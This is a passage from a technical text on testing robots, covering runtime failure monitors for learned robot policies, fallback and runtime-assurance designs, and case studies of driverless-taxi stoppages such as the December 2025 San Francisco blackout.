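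In *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger describe a more gradual approach, used in ten months of tests on a hospital-style disinfection robot. The robot carries ultraviolet lamps that can harm people, so it has to detect anyone nearby and switch the lamps off. Engineers first tested detection with the robot standing still, then hid part of the person behind furniture, and later made the robot turn and drive. They concentrated on distances at which they weren't sure the sensors would work. But all the specified detection tests used natural light, the same room and one person at a time, which shows that even careful field tests can leave out conditions such as crowds or dark corridors.

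Keeping good records was harder than the team expected. The engineers had built a tool to document every test, but used it only occasionally because it took too much time. Ortega and colleagues could not connect 238 recordings to any test report. The formal incident reports were mostly about hardware, while the test reports focused on software, so a reader with only one set would get a distorted picture of what went wrong. Automatically logging commands, software versions and operator inputs would avoid much of this record-keeping.

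Independent scoring keeps developers from redefining success after they see the results. It works best if the scorers also publish every run and count a robot that never left the start as a failure. The runs affected by CoSTAR's hardware trouble belong in the record of its whole system, even if researchers exclude them when studying its navigation software.

Running the robot until it fails is the least used practice. If a run ends after an hour, a robot that was about to overheat looks the same as one with plenty of margin. Once the scored run is over, organisers could thicken the smoke or weaken the radio link in steps until the robot can no longer do its job. The disinfection team came closest to this. In its exploratory sessions, one engineer looked for ways to make the robot fail, and the team added useful cases to its later tests.

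Such trials need to define failure as something that happens before serious damage, such as the robot losing track of its position or stopping for five minutes. Otherwise teams will protect their machines, as they did at the Robotics Challenge rehearsal. The trials also need barriers and an independent emergency stop, since a robot near its limit may leave its route, as the cleaning robot did in Shanghai.

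## Can a robot tell that it is out of its depth?

In the Subterranean Challenge final, one CERBERUS robot repeatedly walked into a false wall for several minutes without detecting that it was making no progress. A runtime monitor is a component that checks for such problems while the robot works and raises an alarm so that the robot can stop, slow down or call for help.

Some monitors detect unusual input, such as a picture unlike any in the training data. Some check whether the assumptions behind the robot's behaviour still hold, for example that its wheels turn at the speed assumed in its plan. Others estimate whether the task is about to fail. Operators usually care most about failure, but examples of it are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, so engineers often monitor for unusual input instead.

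### Novelty and failure

Novelty is an unreliable sign of failure because robots often cope with it. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) added mild noise to a simulated robot arm's camera pictures. A novelty score for the wrist camera distinguished noisy from clean pictures fairly well, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.82. This means that a randomly chosen noisy picture had an 82% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clean one, compared with 50% for guessing. But the arm succeeded about as often with the noise as without it, so an alarm based on this score would have interrupted the robot unnecessarily.

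A robot can also fail in familiar scenes. On the benchmark's standard starting scenes, the same policy still failed about half the time after ten rounds of additional training. About 44% of the variation in its results came from differences between repeated attempts at the same starting scene, which a monitor that uses only the first picture cannot predict.

### Distance from the training data

Like predictive red teaming, Keller and colleagues' method works on the list of numbers into which a policy converts each observation. It stores the lists for the robot's training demonstrations and measures how well they cover a new one. With a single stored list at distance d from the new one, the score is approximately

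u = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The score is 0 for an exact match, 0.63 at distance ℓ and 0.98 at distance 2ℓ. With thousands of stored lists, the calculation also allows for overlap, so ten nearly identical demonstrations count for little more than one. The method requires no examples of failure and leaves the policy unchanged.

Two versions of the score were good at identifying which tasks would be hard for the robot, but counting the demonstrations of each task worked as well. Within a task, they predicted failure from the first observation with AUROCs of only 0.57 and 0.61. These figures rose to 0.76 and 0.79 when the researchers included disturbances such as reworded instructions and a blacked-out wrist camera. Some of those disturbances were drastic, and the blackout alone cut the policy's success rate from 79% in undisturbed scenes to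 zero. The method is therefore better at detecting large changes than at predicting which ordinary attempts will fail.

Keller and colleagues also scored each kind of input separately, which can help locate a fault. When the robot received a gripper position that was wrong by three centimetres, the two scores for the whole policy had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.62, while a score for the position readings alone had 1.00. But separate scores miss unfamiliar combinations. When the instruction came from another task and named objects that weren't in the scene, every input looked familiar by itself, and only scores computed from the inputs together detected the mismatch.

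### Disagreement and confidence

Another approach is to train two copies of a policy on the same data in a different order. Where the data are plentiful, the copies should choose similar movements. Where they are sparse, the copies have less reason to agree. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, apply this to policies that start with random numbers and turn them into a movement in small steps. At each step, the first copy's velocity v₁ and the second copy's velocity v₂ describe how the numbers should change. The disagreement score averages

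s/(1 − s) · ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

over the steps, where s runs from 0 at the start towards 1 at the finished movement. Disagreement late in the process therefore counts more.

The researchers tested the score in two simulated environments and on a real robot arm, adding background objects such as fruit or a pan to make the scenes unfamiliar. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag, was 72%, compared with 64% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. It did not flag 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors that looked only for unusual observations. If the 72% and 81% figures cover the same runs, the score caught about 63% of the failures.

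More copies improve accuracy but take longer to run. On the real arm, using four copies raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78% and the extra computing time from 89 to 251 milliseconds. Römer and colleagues made their copies from one pre-trained policy, so the copies can inherit the same error and agree on the wrong movement.

Some of the same researchers developed a robot that stops and waits for help when it is unsure what to do. The Technical University of Munich's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), a press release from November, reports that retraining on those uncertain situations cut the training needed by up to 20%. That is evidence that the robot's uncertainty helps in choosing what to teach it. The release also claims that the robot can keep learning without putting people at risk, but it gives no rate of missed cases or false alarms.

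A single model can also estimate its own uncertainty. *LM-X* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model to predict how large the errors in its movements are likely to be. The model learns to give high estimates where its training errors were large, but training doesn't determine its estimates for situations that weren't in the training data. The paper therefore states that the estimate doesn't certify safety on unfamiliar input.

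Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) show in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* that a model's confidence can perform very differently on damaged input and on new input. They used models that recognise what a person is doing from data such as wearable-camera video or motion readings. A robot would act on a confident prediction and otherwise switch to a cautious fallback. To damage the input, they removed up to half the frames, added noise or shuffled the order, then measured the rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and its errors. The correlation averaged 0.296 (0 would mean no relationship), which is modest but useful. On one dataset with undamaged input, a similar correlation of 0.288 corresponded to an AUROC of 0.666, meaning that a wrong prediction had a higher uncertainty than a right one about two times in three. Acting only on the most confident tenth of predictions reduced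 the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%.

The paper reports that a confidence threshold reduced the error rate on that dataset from 38.8% to 11.5% when half the frames were missing. This is one of its larger claims, and it is hard to accept as it stands. The researchers had set the threshold to keep 80% of undamaged cases, and average uncertainty hardly changed when frames were missing. But if the model also kept 80% of the damaged cases, at least 23.5% of those it kept would be wrong, even if every rejected case was an error. Either the model rejected far more cases than intended or the paper counts errors differently here.

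The model's confidence did not reliably show when the activity itself was new. The researchers withheld a fifth of the activity classes from training and checked whether uncertainty was higher for the unseen ones. The AUROC was 0.49 on one dataset, close to chance, and 0.42 and 0.35 on the other two. A value below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident about unseen activities than known ones. On the dataset with an AUROC of 0.35, it gave its top answer an average probability of 74% for unseen activities and 66% for known ones, probably because the unseen activities resembled known ones. When the researchers withheld the rarest classes instead, the AUROC on that dataset rose to 0.67.

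Confidence also ranked errors reliably only in models above a certain accuracy, which ranged from about 33 to 70% depending on the dataset. A robot's confidence could therefore become uninformative just as its performance declines, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because Gaus and colleagues produced the weaker models by training them on less data, and the correlation held up reasonably well when they damaged the input. They also used only recorded data and a small navigation simulation, with no physical robot.

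### Checking predictions and assumptions

A robot with a model of its surroundings can compare what it predicted with what happened. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a method in which the robot first simulates its task many times. The simulations provide a range of predicted states for each moment and a measure of confidence in the outcome, such as reaching the goal within 60 seconds. During the task, the robot calculates a surprise index for each quantity its designers chose to monitor. The index is the total predicted probability of all values less likely than the one observed.

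Suppose the robot expects to have travelled 10 metres, with a bell-shaped uncertainty whose standard deviation is half a metre. If it has travelled 10.2 metres, the index is about 0.69, which is no cause for concern. If it has travelled 11 metres, the index is about 0.05. When the lowest index falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its present state and reports its new confidence to the operator. This avoids repeating a computationally demanding simulation when nothing has changed.

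In simulated and live navigation trials, the index responded to unexpected observations. However, the new forecast comes from the same model that just made a poor prediction. If mud has slowed the robot and the model doesn't include mud, the forecast will start from the right place but predict that the robot will speed up again. A robot may also respond to a mismatch by correcting the wrong thing, as Ingenuity did on its sixth flight.

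Engineers can instead write down what each part of the software assumes and check those assumptions directly. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) did this in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* for a simulated robot that navigates to a charger. The mapping software assumed, among other things, that the camera images were up to date and that nothing except the charger was red. The planner assumed that nothing else in the scene moved, and the controller assumed that the robot drove straight.

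A small program checks each assumption and produces a score. The robot then looks for past moments with similar scores and calculates how much longer than planned the rest of the task took in those cases. If t is the time already spent, C the planned time remaining and η this ratio, the forecast for the total time is

t + ηC.

For example, if a robot is 40 seconds into its task and plans to need another 60, a similar case that took 1.5 times as long as planned would give a forecast of 130 seconds in total. Each similar case gives its own forecast, and the predicted chance of success is the share of forecasts that meet the deadline, weighted by how similar each case is.

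An explicit check can be very effective at detecting the fault it covers. When Keller and colleagues froze the wrist camera's picture during a task, their scores and the disagreement score detected the change with AUROCs of only 0.65 to 0.70. A program that looks for identical consecutive pictures should catch this fault almost every time. But somebody has to think of each assumption and write a check for it. Cao and colleagues listed the camera's position among their assumptions but included no check for it in their experiments.

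Cao and colleagues therefore added progress checks, such as the robot's average speed and the share of the distance covered. These can reveal trouble whose cause nobody listed. A progress check would probably have detected the CERBERUS robot's trouble at the false wall, but only after the robot had wasted some time. They report accurate predictions in two simulations and on a real arm that arranged blocks. They also acknowledge that the effort of building the checks could have gone into improving the robot.

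### Predicting failure and setting the threshold

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a system that combines two signals. The first is how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. One neural network with fixed random settings turns each observation into numbers, and another learns to copy its output on familiar data. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar data, so FIPER uses the difference between the two outputs to measure novelty. For the second signal, FIPER samples many movements that the policy might make next and calculates their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. Entropy stays low if the movements form a few tight groups, which is useful because a robot that could pass an obstacle on either side isn't necessarily confused. FIPER adds up each signal over a short period and raises an alarm only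 when both totals are too high.

The thresholds come from conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses only successful runs. In its simplest form, testers record the highest score in each of n successful runs and set the threshold at the k-th highest of these values. If a new successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The probability of a false alarm at any time during the run is therefore at most

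k/(n + 1).

With 50 runs and the threshold at the fifth-highest value, the false-alarm rate is at most 5/51, or just under 10%. With only ten runs, the number the researchers had for each physical task, the lowest false-alarm rate this simple method can guarantee is one in 11.

The guarantee requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally probable in any order. Independent runs in the same conditions are exchangeable. A run in smoke is not exchangeable with 50 calibration runs in clear air, because the smoke could only have appeared in the last run. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold in unfamiliar conditions, which is where people most want a monitor.

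Even in familiar conditions, the guarantee limits only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Römer and colleagues point out that a guarantee about detecting failures would require examples of failure, and would cover only failures like those examples.

The table shows FIPER's results with different alarm rules, averaged over five tasks that included folding a rope and pushing a chair.

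| Alarm when | Type of threshold | Failures caught (%) | False alarms in successful runs (%) | Covered by the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Separate for each moment | 91 | 35 | No |
| Both signals are high | Band around the average | 72 | 16 | Yes |
| Both signals are high | Constant | 59 | 13 | Yes |
| Either signal is high | Constant | 93 | 57 | No |

The rule that the researchers preferred for its accuracy and speed has no guaranteed limit on false alarms, and it interrupts about one successful run in three. The two rules with a guarantee were set to allow at most 1 to 10% false alarms, but their measured rates were 16 and 13%. Some of the successful runs took place in deliberately altered conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover, so these rates don't contradict the mathematics. They do show that false alarms can exceed the limit when conditions change.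 The researchers also chose the type of threshold and the length of the period that worked best across these five tasks, so FIPER might do somewhat worse on a new task.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the robot is rarely out of its depth. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is beyond the robot, and its monitor catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm in 2% of the situations the robot could handle. In 100,000 situations, 100 are beyond the robot, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises 1,998 false alarms in the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, about 4.5%.

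If each situation lasts one second, the operator gets about 75 alarms an hour, of which three or four are real. Many people would soon ignore them. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring two monitors to agree. If both have the rates in the example and their errors are independent, about 69% of the joint alarms are real, but the pair catches only about 90% of the dangerous situations. Two monitors that use the same camera often make the same mistake, so the gain is usually smaller in practice.

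The share of alarms that are real also depends on where the robot works. If one situation in five is beyond the robot, as might happen in a burning building, 92% of the same monitor's alarms are real. That figure assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 2%, which is doubtful because an unfamiliar place also contains many things that are new but harmless. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, only 44% of the alarms would be real. Testers therefore can't judge a monitor by the share of real alarms in a laboratory where they caused half the failures themselves.

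### How to test a monitor

Testers should measure the monitor's missed failures and false alarms separately, in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. They can use successful runs in unfamiliar conditions to check whether the monitor mistakes harmless novelty for danger, and failures in familiar conditions to check whether it detects anything besides novelty.

During these tests, the monitor should record its alarms without acting on them. If the robot stops at every alarm, testers can't tell whether it would have succeeded. Where a failure could hurt someone or wreck the robot, testers can let the run continue in simulation or use a separate emergency stop.

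The zero-failure formula applies here too, with robot failures in place of missions. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of failures, testers need to see it catch all of 59 independent failures. A reliable robot rarely fails, so its monitor is harder to test.

An alarm is also useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. FIPER's preferred rule raised its correct alarms, on average, after 30% of the longest time allowed for the task. This figure doesn't measure warning time. A robot that drops a glass after 10% of the allowed time and raises an alarm at 30% has given no warning. Testers should measure the time between the alarm and the moment harm becomes unavoidable, then compare it with the time the robot needs to reach a safe state. If a vehicle needs three seconds to stop, an alarm two seconds before a collision counts as a miss.

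Comparing a monitor with very simple alternatives can show that its score is misleading. Römer and colleagues found that methods which add up uncertainty from the start of a run recognised failures largely because failed runs last longer. A timer might have done nearly as well, though it too would have been too late. Similarly, a count of demonstrations did as well as Keller and colleagues' scores. When such a simple measure does as well as a monitor, the monitor's accuracy is poor evidence that it can recognise new kinds of trouble.

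### The regress

A monitor is supposed to cover conditions that nobody thought to test, but testers can try it only on novelties that somebody chose. In the studies above, researchers chose the fruit, the pan, the frozen picture and the withheld activities. A monitor that catches all of these could still miss a drifting fishing net. Adding a second monitor to watch the first leaves the same problem, because someone has to choose the novelties for testing that one too.

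Keller and colleagues' novelty score rises towards its maximum for any observation far from all the training data, so nobody has to supply examples of what is new. This is an advantage over a detector trained on a list of known hazards. But the score measures distance using the policy's own internal numbers. If the policy converts a new hazard into almost the same numbers as something familiar, the distance is small and the monitor raises no alarm. Keller and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen and do nothing in training to prevent it. Unfamiliar cases can be mistaken for familiar ones, as when the models in Gaus and colleagues' study confidently classified unseen activities as known ones.

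Testers can also measure how well a monitor generalises by hiding some novelties from its developers. They might tune it on nine kinds of disturbance, test it on a tenth, and repeat this until each kind has been held out once. If it does well every time, it is probably not just recognising the disturbances it was tuned on. The result still depends on how different the hidden kinds are. On one dataset, Gaus and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.35 or 0.67 depending on which activities they withheld, and testers can't know in advance which of those splits a real novelty will resemble.

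Another answer is to monitor consequences. A net, a jammed wheel and a strong current all slow an underwater vehicle down, so a check on its speed can catch all three without a list of causes. This is probably the strongest answer, but it works badly when the first visible effect is the harm itself. For example, a walking robot may make normal progress until it steps onto a weak floor and falls through.

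In real operation, robots encounter unfamiliar conditions that nobody chose. If the monitor runs silently on every mission, engineers can check after each failure whether it would have raised an alarm in time. This is the only direct evidence about real surprises, but it is available only after failures have happened, and a small fleet may take years to record 59 failures. Until then, designers shouldn't let safety depend on the alarm alone. They can, for example, limit the robot's speed near people whether or not its monitor detects anything unusual.

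## Does the fallback work when it is needed?

An alarm prevents harm only if the robot then does something safe. Its fallback is the simpler or more cautious behaviour it switches to.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a tight turn in an F-16, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He could not respond to the cockpit's pull-up warning or to his instructor's three radio calls. An automatic fallback system then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, saving the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) presents the rescue as an example of runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor can override a less trusted controller and hand over to a fallback.

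### From the primary controller to the backup

The primary controller performs the robot's task. It can be a person, a conventional planner or a learned policy, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. A monitor tracks the robot's state and the primary controller's commands, and a switching rule determines when the backup controller takes over. The backup does something much simpler, such as braking, so engineers can analyse it thoroughly.

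The robot has to switch to its fallback before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall at 100 miles per hour, two feet away. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller could stop it in time. A robot is therefore safe only in states from which it can keep avoiding harm, not in every state where no harm has happened yet. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, a widely used design that builds on this idea. Its designers work out the states from which the fallback can always recover, and the system switches when the robot reaches the edge of that set.

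For a car heading towards a wall, the edge is easy to calculate. If the car travels at speed v, can brake at a rate a, and needs time τ to detect the danger and respond, the backup has to take over at a distance of at least

vτ + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. If wet leaves reduce the braking to 2 metres per second squared, it needs 30 metres. The monitor still switches at 15, so the car hits the wall at nearly 8 metres per second. The monitor, the switching rule and the brakes all worked as intended, and the car crashed only because it had less grip than the designers assumed.

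Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid if the real system deviates significantly from it. Designers can allow for a range of braking rates and assume the worst one, but then the car brakes at 30 metres even on a dry road, and its braking rate on ice might still fall outside the range.

Engineers often can't work out all the recoverable states of a complex robot in advance. The robot's computer can instead keep simulating the backup manoeuvre from the robot's present state and check that it ends in a state the robot can maintain. A ground vehicle can stop, an aeroplane can fly in circles and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues note that these predictions may be less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

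The system also needs a rule for switching back. In *SOTER* (2018), a runtime assurance framework for robots, the monitor checks the robot's state at fixed intervals and hands over to the safe controller if some sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe states within the next two intervals. It returns control to the main controller only when the robot has reached a smaller set of safer states. Without that margin, the system might switch back and forth between controllers at the boundary.

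Runtime assurance suits learned policies because developers can replace the policy without verifying the backup again. But Hobbs and colleagues don't think it removes the need for some confidence in the primary controller. A poor policy would keep taking the robot to the edge of the states it can recover from, where an error in the monitor or backup matters most.

### Stepping down in layers

With one backup, a robot has only two levels of performance, and the lower one is often a complete stop. A layered design adds levels in between. *Robust degradation and enhancement of robot mission behaviour in unpredictable environments* describes one such design, a "stack of models" in which each lower model has weaker assumptions and guarantees. The design is for controllers that software generates from written mission rules, and it lets the robot return to a higher level when the environment behaves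 as expected again.

The table shows an invented stack for a robot that maps a smoke-filled building.

| Level | Assumptions | Guaranteed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera, laser scanner and radio work | Maps every room and keeps clear of people |
| 2 | Laser scanner and radio work | Makes a coarse map slowly and keeps clear of people |
| 3 | Laser scanner works and the route back is open | Returns to the entrance |
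| 4 | Brakes work and the floor is level | Stops and sounds a beacon |

Even level 4, the lowest, assumes that the robot can stop safely where it is. On a staircase, it may slide down instead. Levels 1 to 3 also share a laser scanner, so soot on its lens would take the robot straight from full mapping at level 1 to a stop at level 4, bypassing the two levels in between.

Testers therefore have to cover the moves between levels as well as the levels. Four levels allow six downward moves, including those that skip a level. By the zero-failure formula, showing that each move fails less than 5% of the time requires 59 successful trials per move, or 354 in total. The upward moves need trials too.

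### A safe state within reach

A fallback has to start in time, lead to a safe state that the robot can reach, and not depend on whatever has failed. The accuracy of the monitor limits how early the fallback can start. When a driverless car can't continue, it should reach a safe, stable state, such as being parked at the roadside, which is called the minimal risk condition.

A car may have no roadside space to pull into. In a February 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), the driverless taxi company Waymo describes a tool for moving a car that has stopped in a high-speed lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to creep off the road at 2 miles per hour. Nobody had used the tool outside training by the date of the letter, so there was no evidence yet of how well it works on a busy road.

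It is easy to overlook that a fallback may depend on whatever has failed. The F-16's warnings were timely, but they depended on the pilot, who had failed. Ingenuity's emergency landing on Flight 71 had the same weakness because it needed the speed estimate that the navigation trouble had made unreliable.

A backup can be much less useful if even a few of the primary controller's failures have causes that also disable the backup. Suppose the primary controller fails on one mission in 1,000 and the backup fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on one mission in 100,000. But if 5% of the primary controller's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, both fail on about one mission in 17,000. Testers who try the backup only while everything else works would measure its failure rate as one in 100 and miss the shared causes.

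### When stopping does harm

In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, stopped after a collision in San Francisco, then tried to pull over while a pedestrian was still underneath it, dragging her. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

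Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another collision. Here the fallback did harm, and staying put would have been safer. A car therefore needs to determine what it hit and where that person or object is now, which may be hard when the collision has damaged or blocked its sensors. Waymo says in its letter that its cars are also designed to pull over when they detect a collision, with or without confirmation from remote staff. Testers should try this manoeuvre with a dummy under the car as well as on an empty road.

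Many machines come to a harmless stop when someone cuts the power, but a legged robot that has to keep balancing falls over. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most robot standards assume the machine is fixed in place or stable without active control. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard for industrial robots that could become unstable without power. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, an article by Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting. By June 2026 the draft had reached committee consultation, an early stage.

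The finished standard will probably contain little about the conditions that matter most here. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out underground use, extreme climates and explosive atmospheres, so it would not cover a humanoid searching a burning house.

A legged robot could crouch before its motors lose power, but its motors, balance sensors and control software would then have to keep working for a few more seconds. Crouching first is a poor choice if someone pressed the emergency stop because the robot was crushing a hand. Testers need to try both the crouch and an immediate power cut, including on stairs and with a person nearby.

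### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, and puts Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000 cars. *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) puts the fleet at more than 800 for the Bay Area.

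Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, though they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power outage. However, the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation, the staff fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion. Cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and some stopped in the middle of the junction.

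At 4 p.m. Waymo told a newspaper that it was still serving the city and monitoring the situation. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine from reaching an active fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The mayor kept sending the locations of stuck cars, and at 8:24 p.m. the chief executive replied that all were clear. Waymo had told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service the next day.

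At a city hearing in March 2026, officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Since the fleet was smaller than that, the SFCTA figure must count stoppages, and some cars stalled more than once.

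The SFCTA also reports at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The phone line for emergency workers was overloaded. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), and the city's dispatchers made 31 calls in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

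The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could handle a dark junction. But there were also almost 1,600 long stoppages, about one for every four or five crossings. This ratio isn't a failure rate, because the two counts may overlap: a car could stall and then cross. It does show that counting only the successes makes the day look far better than it was.

### How a fleet fails when each car works

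This could happen without a fault in any one car, because the number of employees needed rises with the rate of requests. Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 800 cars, and each request occupies one employee for a minute. If each car sends a request every two hours, the fleet sends 400 an hour, enough to occupy about 7 employees. At one request per car every ten minutes, the fleet sends 4,800 an hour, enough to occupy 80.

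With fewer than 80 people, cars have to queue for answers. The table shows the effect if requests arrive evenly and each car drives for nine minutes after an answer, then asks again and stands still until it gets the next one.

| Staff available | Minutes stationary per request | Cars stationary at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 80 |
| 60 | 4.3 | 260 |
| 40 | 11 | 440 |
| 20 | 31 | 620 |

On an ordinary day, 20 employees would have plenty of time to spare, and only about 7 cars would be waiting at any moment. In the blackout, 620 cars would be waiting, more than three-quarters of the fleet, even though every car follows the same rules. Asking a person and waiting is a sound fallback for one car, but it fails if the whole fleet needs it at once.

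The one-minute figure is an assumption and may be too high. Waymo's letter says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone responds. At 15 seconds per request, 20 people would be enough even in the blackout. But averages from normal days may not hold at a dark junction full of confused drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. At the hearing, the company would not disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars.

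Waymo had protection against other failures. Its remote staff work at four sites in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and if one site goes down, its work moves automatically to another. This helps much less when demand rises, because the same surge reaches all four sites. The letter also says that a car that loses contact with remote staff can drive on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. In the blackout, many cars apparently had a connection but got no answer. A time limit on waiting would cover that case, which a rule that responds only to a lost connection would miss.

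Stationary cars also make the problem worse by slowing the traffic around them, which can cause other cars to need help. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone then has to move certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car as a separate case.

### Waymo's changes and the stoppages of 2026

Waymo has since changed its software so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage. Cars that receive the message don't need to contact remote staff at a dark junction. The company also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and begun to rank problems by urgency. It didn't say how many staff it had added.

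The software change addresses the cause of the overload and will probably prevent a repeat of the same event. But it works only if someone recognises the outage quickly and the message reaches the cars over mobile networks that may also be failing. It also removes a human check that Waymo says it introduced out of caution, so each crossing may become slightly riskier in exchange for clearer streets. Finding out whether that is a good trade requires counting collisions and near misses at dark junctions as well as stoppages.

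The next large stoppage came after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a park in San Francisco. Some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that they blocked traffic for hours. This time the traffic lights had not failed, and neither account blames a shortage of remote staff. A stopped car keeps using power while its computers and sensors run, so it can wait safely only for a limited time. A test that ends as soon as the car stops would not show whether it runs out of charge while waiting.

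Flooding caused the stoppage of 18 November 2026. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that during heavy rain one car stopped in a flooded crossing and others had to drive around it. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but it still had to pause the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. In May the company had recalled nearly 4,000 cars because one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. After a software update, another drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. Stopping is better than driving into deep water, but the San Francisco cars may have avoided that danger only to create another by blocking the road.

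The three stoppages had different triggers: a surge of requests, a traffic jam that drained batteries, and floods. In each case, though, one outside event affected many cars at once, and waiting in the road was a poor fallback. Fixing one trigger does little to help with the next if the cars still respond by waiting in the road.

Waymo's cars also kept going that month when they should not have. On 5 November three of them drove into a freeway construction zone, one of the incidents that led California to ban its driverless cars from freeways, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. If engineers make the cars more willing to proceed, they may reduce stoppages but increase such incidents, so both need counting after every update.

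Waymo has also begun to withdraw its cars before expected hazards. It paused Bay Area rides from 23 November because of storm forecasts, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). This is a good fallback for a fleet, since a car in its depot can't block an ambulance. But it works only for hazards that can be forecast, and earthquakes give almost no warning.

### Testing the failure path

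Failure-path testing examines what happens from the first fault to the final safe state. Testers usually have to cause the fault themselves, which is called fault injection. The stress tests at Carnegie Mellon University injected invalid data, mainly to find crashes and violations of safety rules. To test a fallback, testers also have to let the robot carry it out in the conditions that would make it necessary.

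Testers should disable the mapping robot's camera in a smoky corridor rather than a clean laboratory. They should try soot on the lens as well as an unplugged camera, because misleading pictures are harder to detect than missing ones.

Testers should also vary when each fault occurs, because a car has many places to stop on a straight, empty road but few in the middle of a left turn. They can use a boundary search in simulation to find the worst moment for each fault, then repeat some of those cases in physical tests. They should include cases near the edge of the recoverable states, such as the car 15 metres from the wall, where errors in the assumed braking or delay show up first.

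Each test should continue well after the robot reaches its supposed safe state. Testers need to check that it stays safe there, that it hasn't blocked an exit, and that people can restart or remove it. They should also run the robot without any fault to find out how often it switches to the fallback unnecessarily, because an unnecessary stop on a busy road is a hazard.

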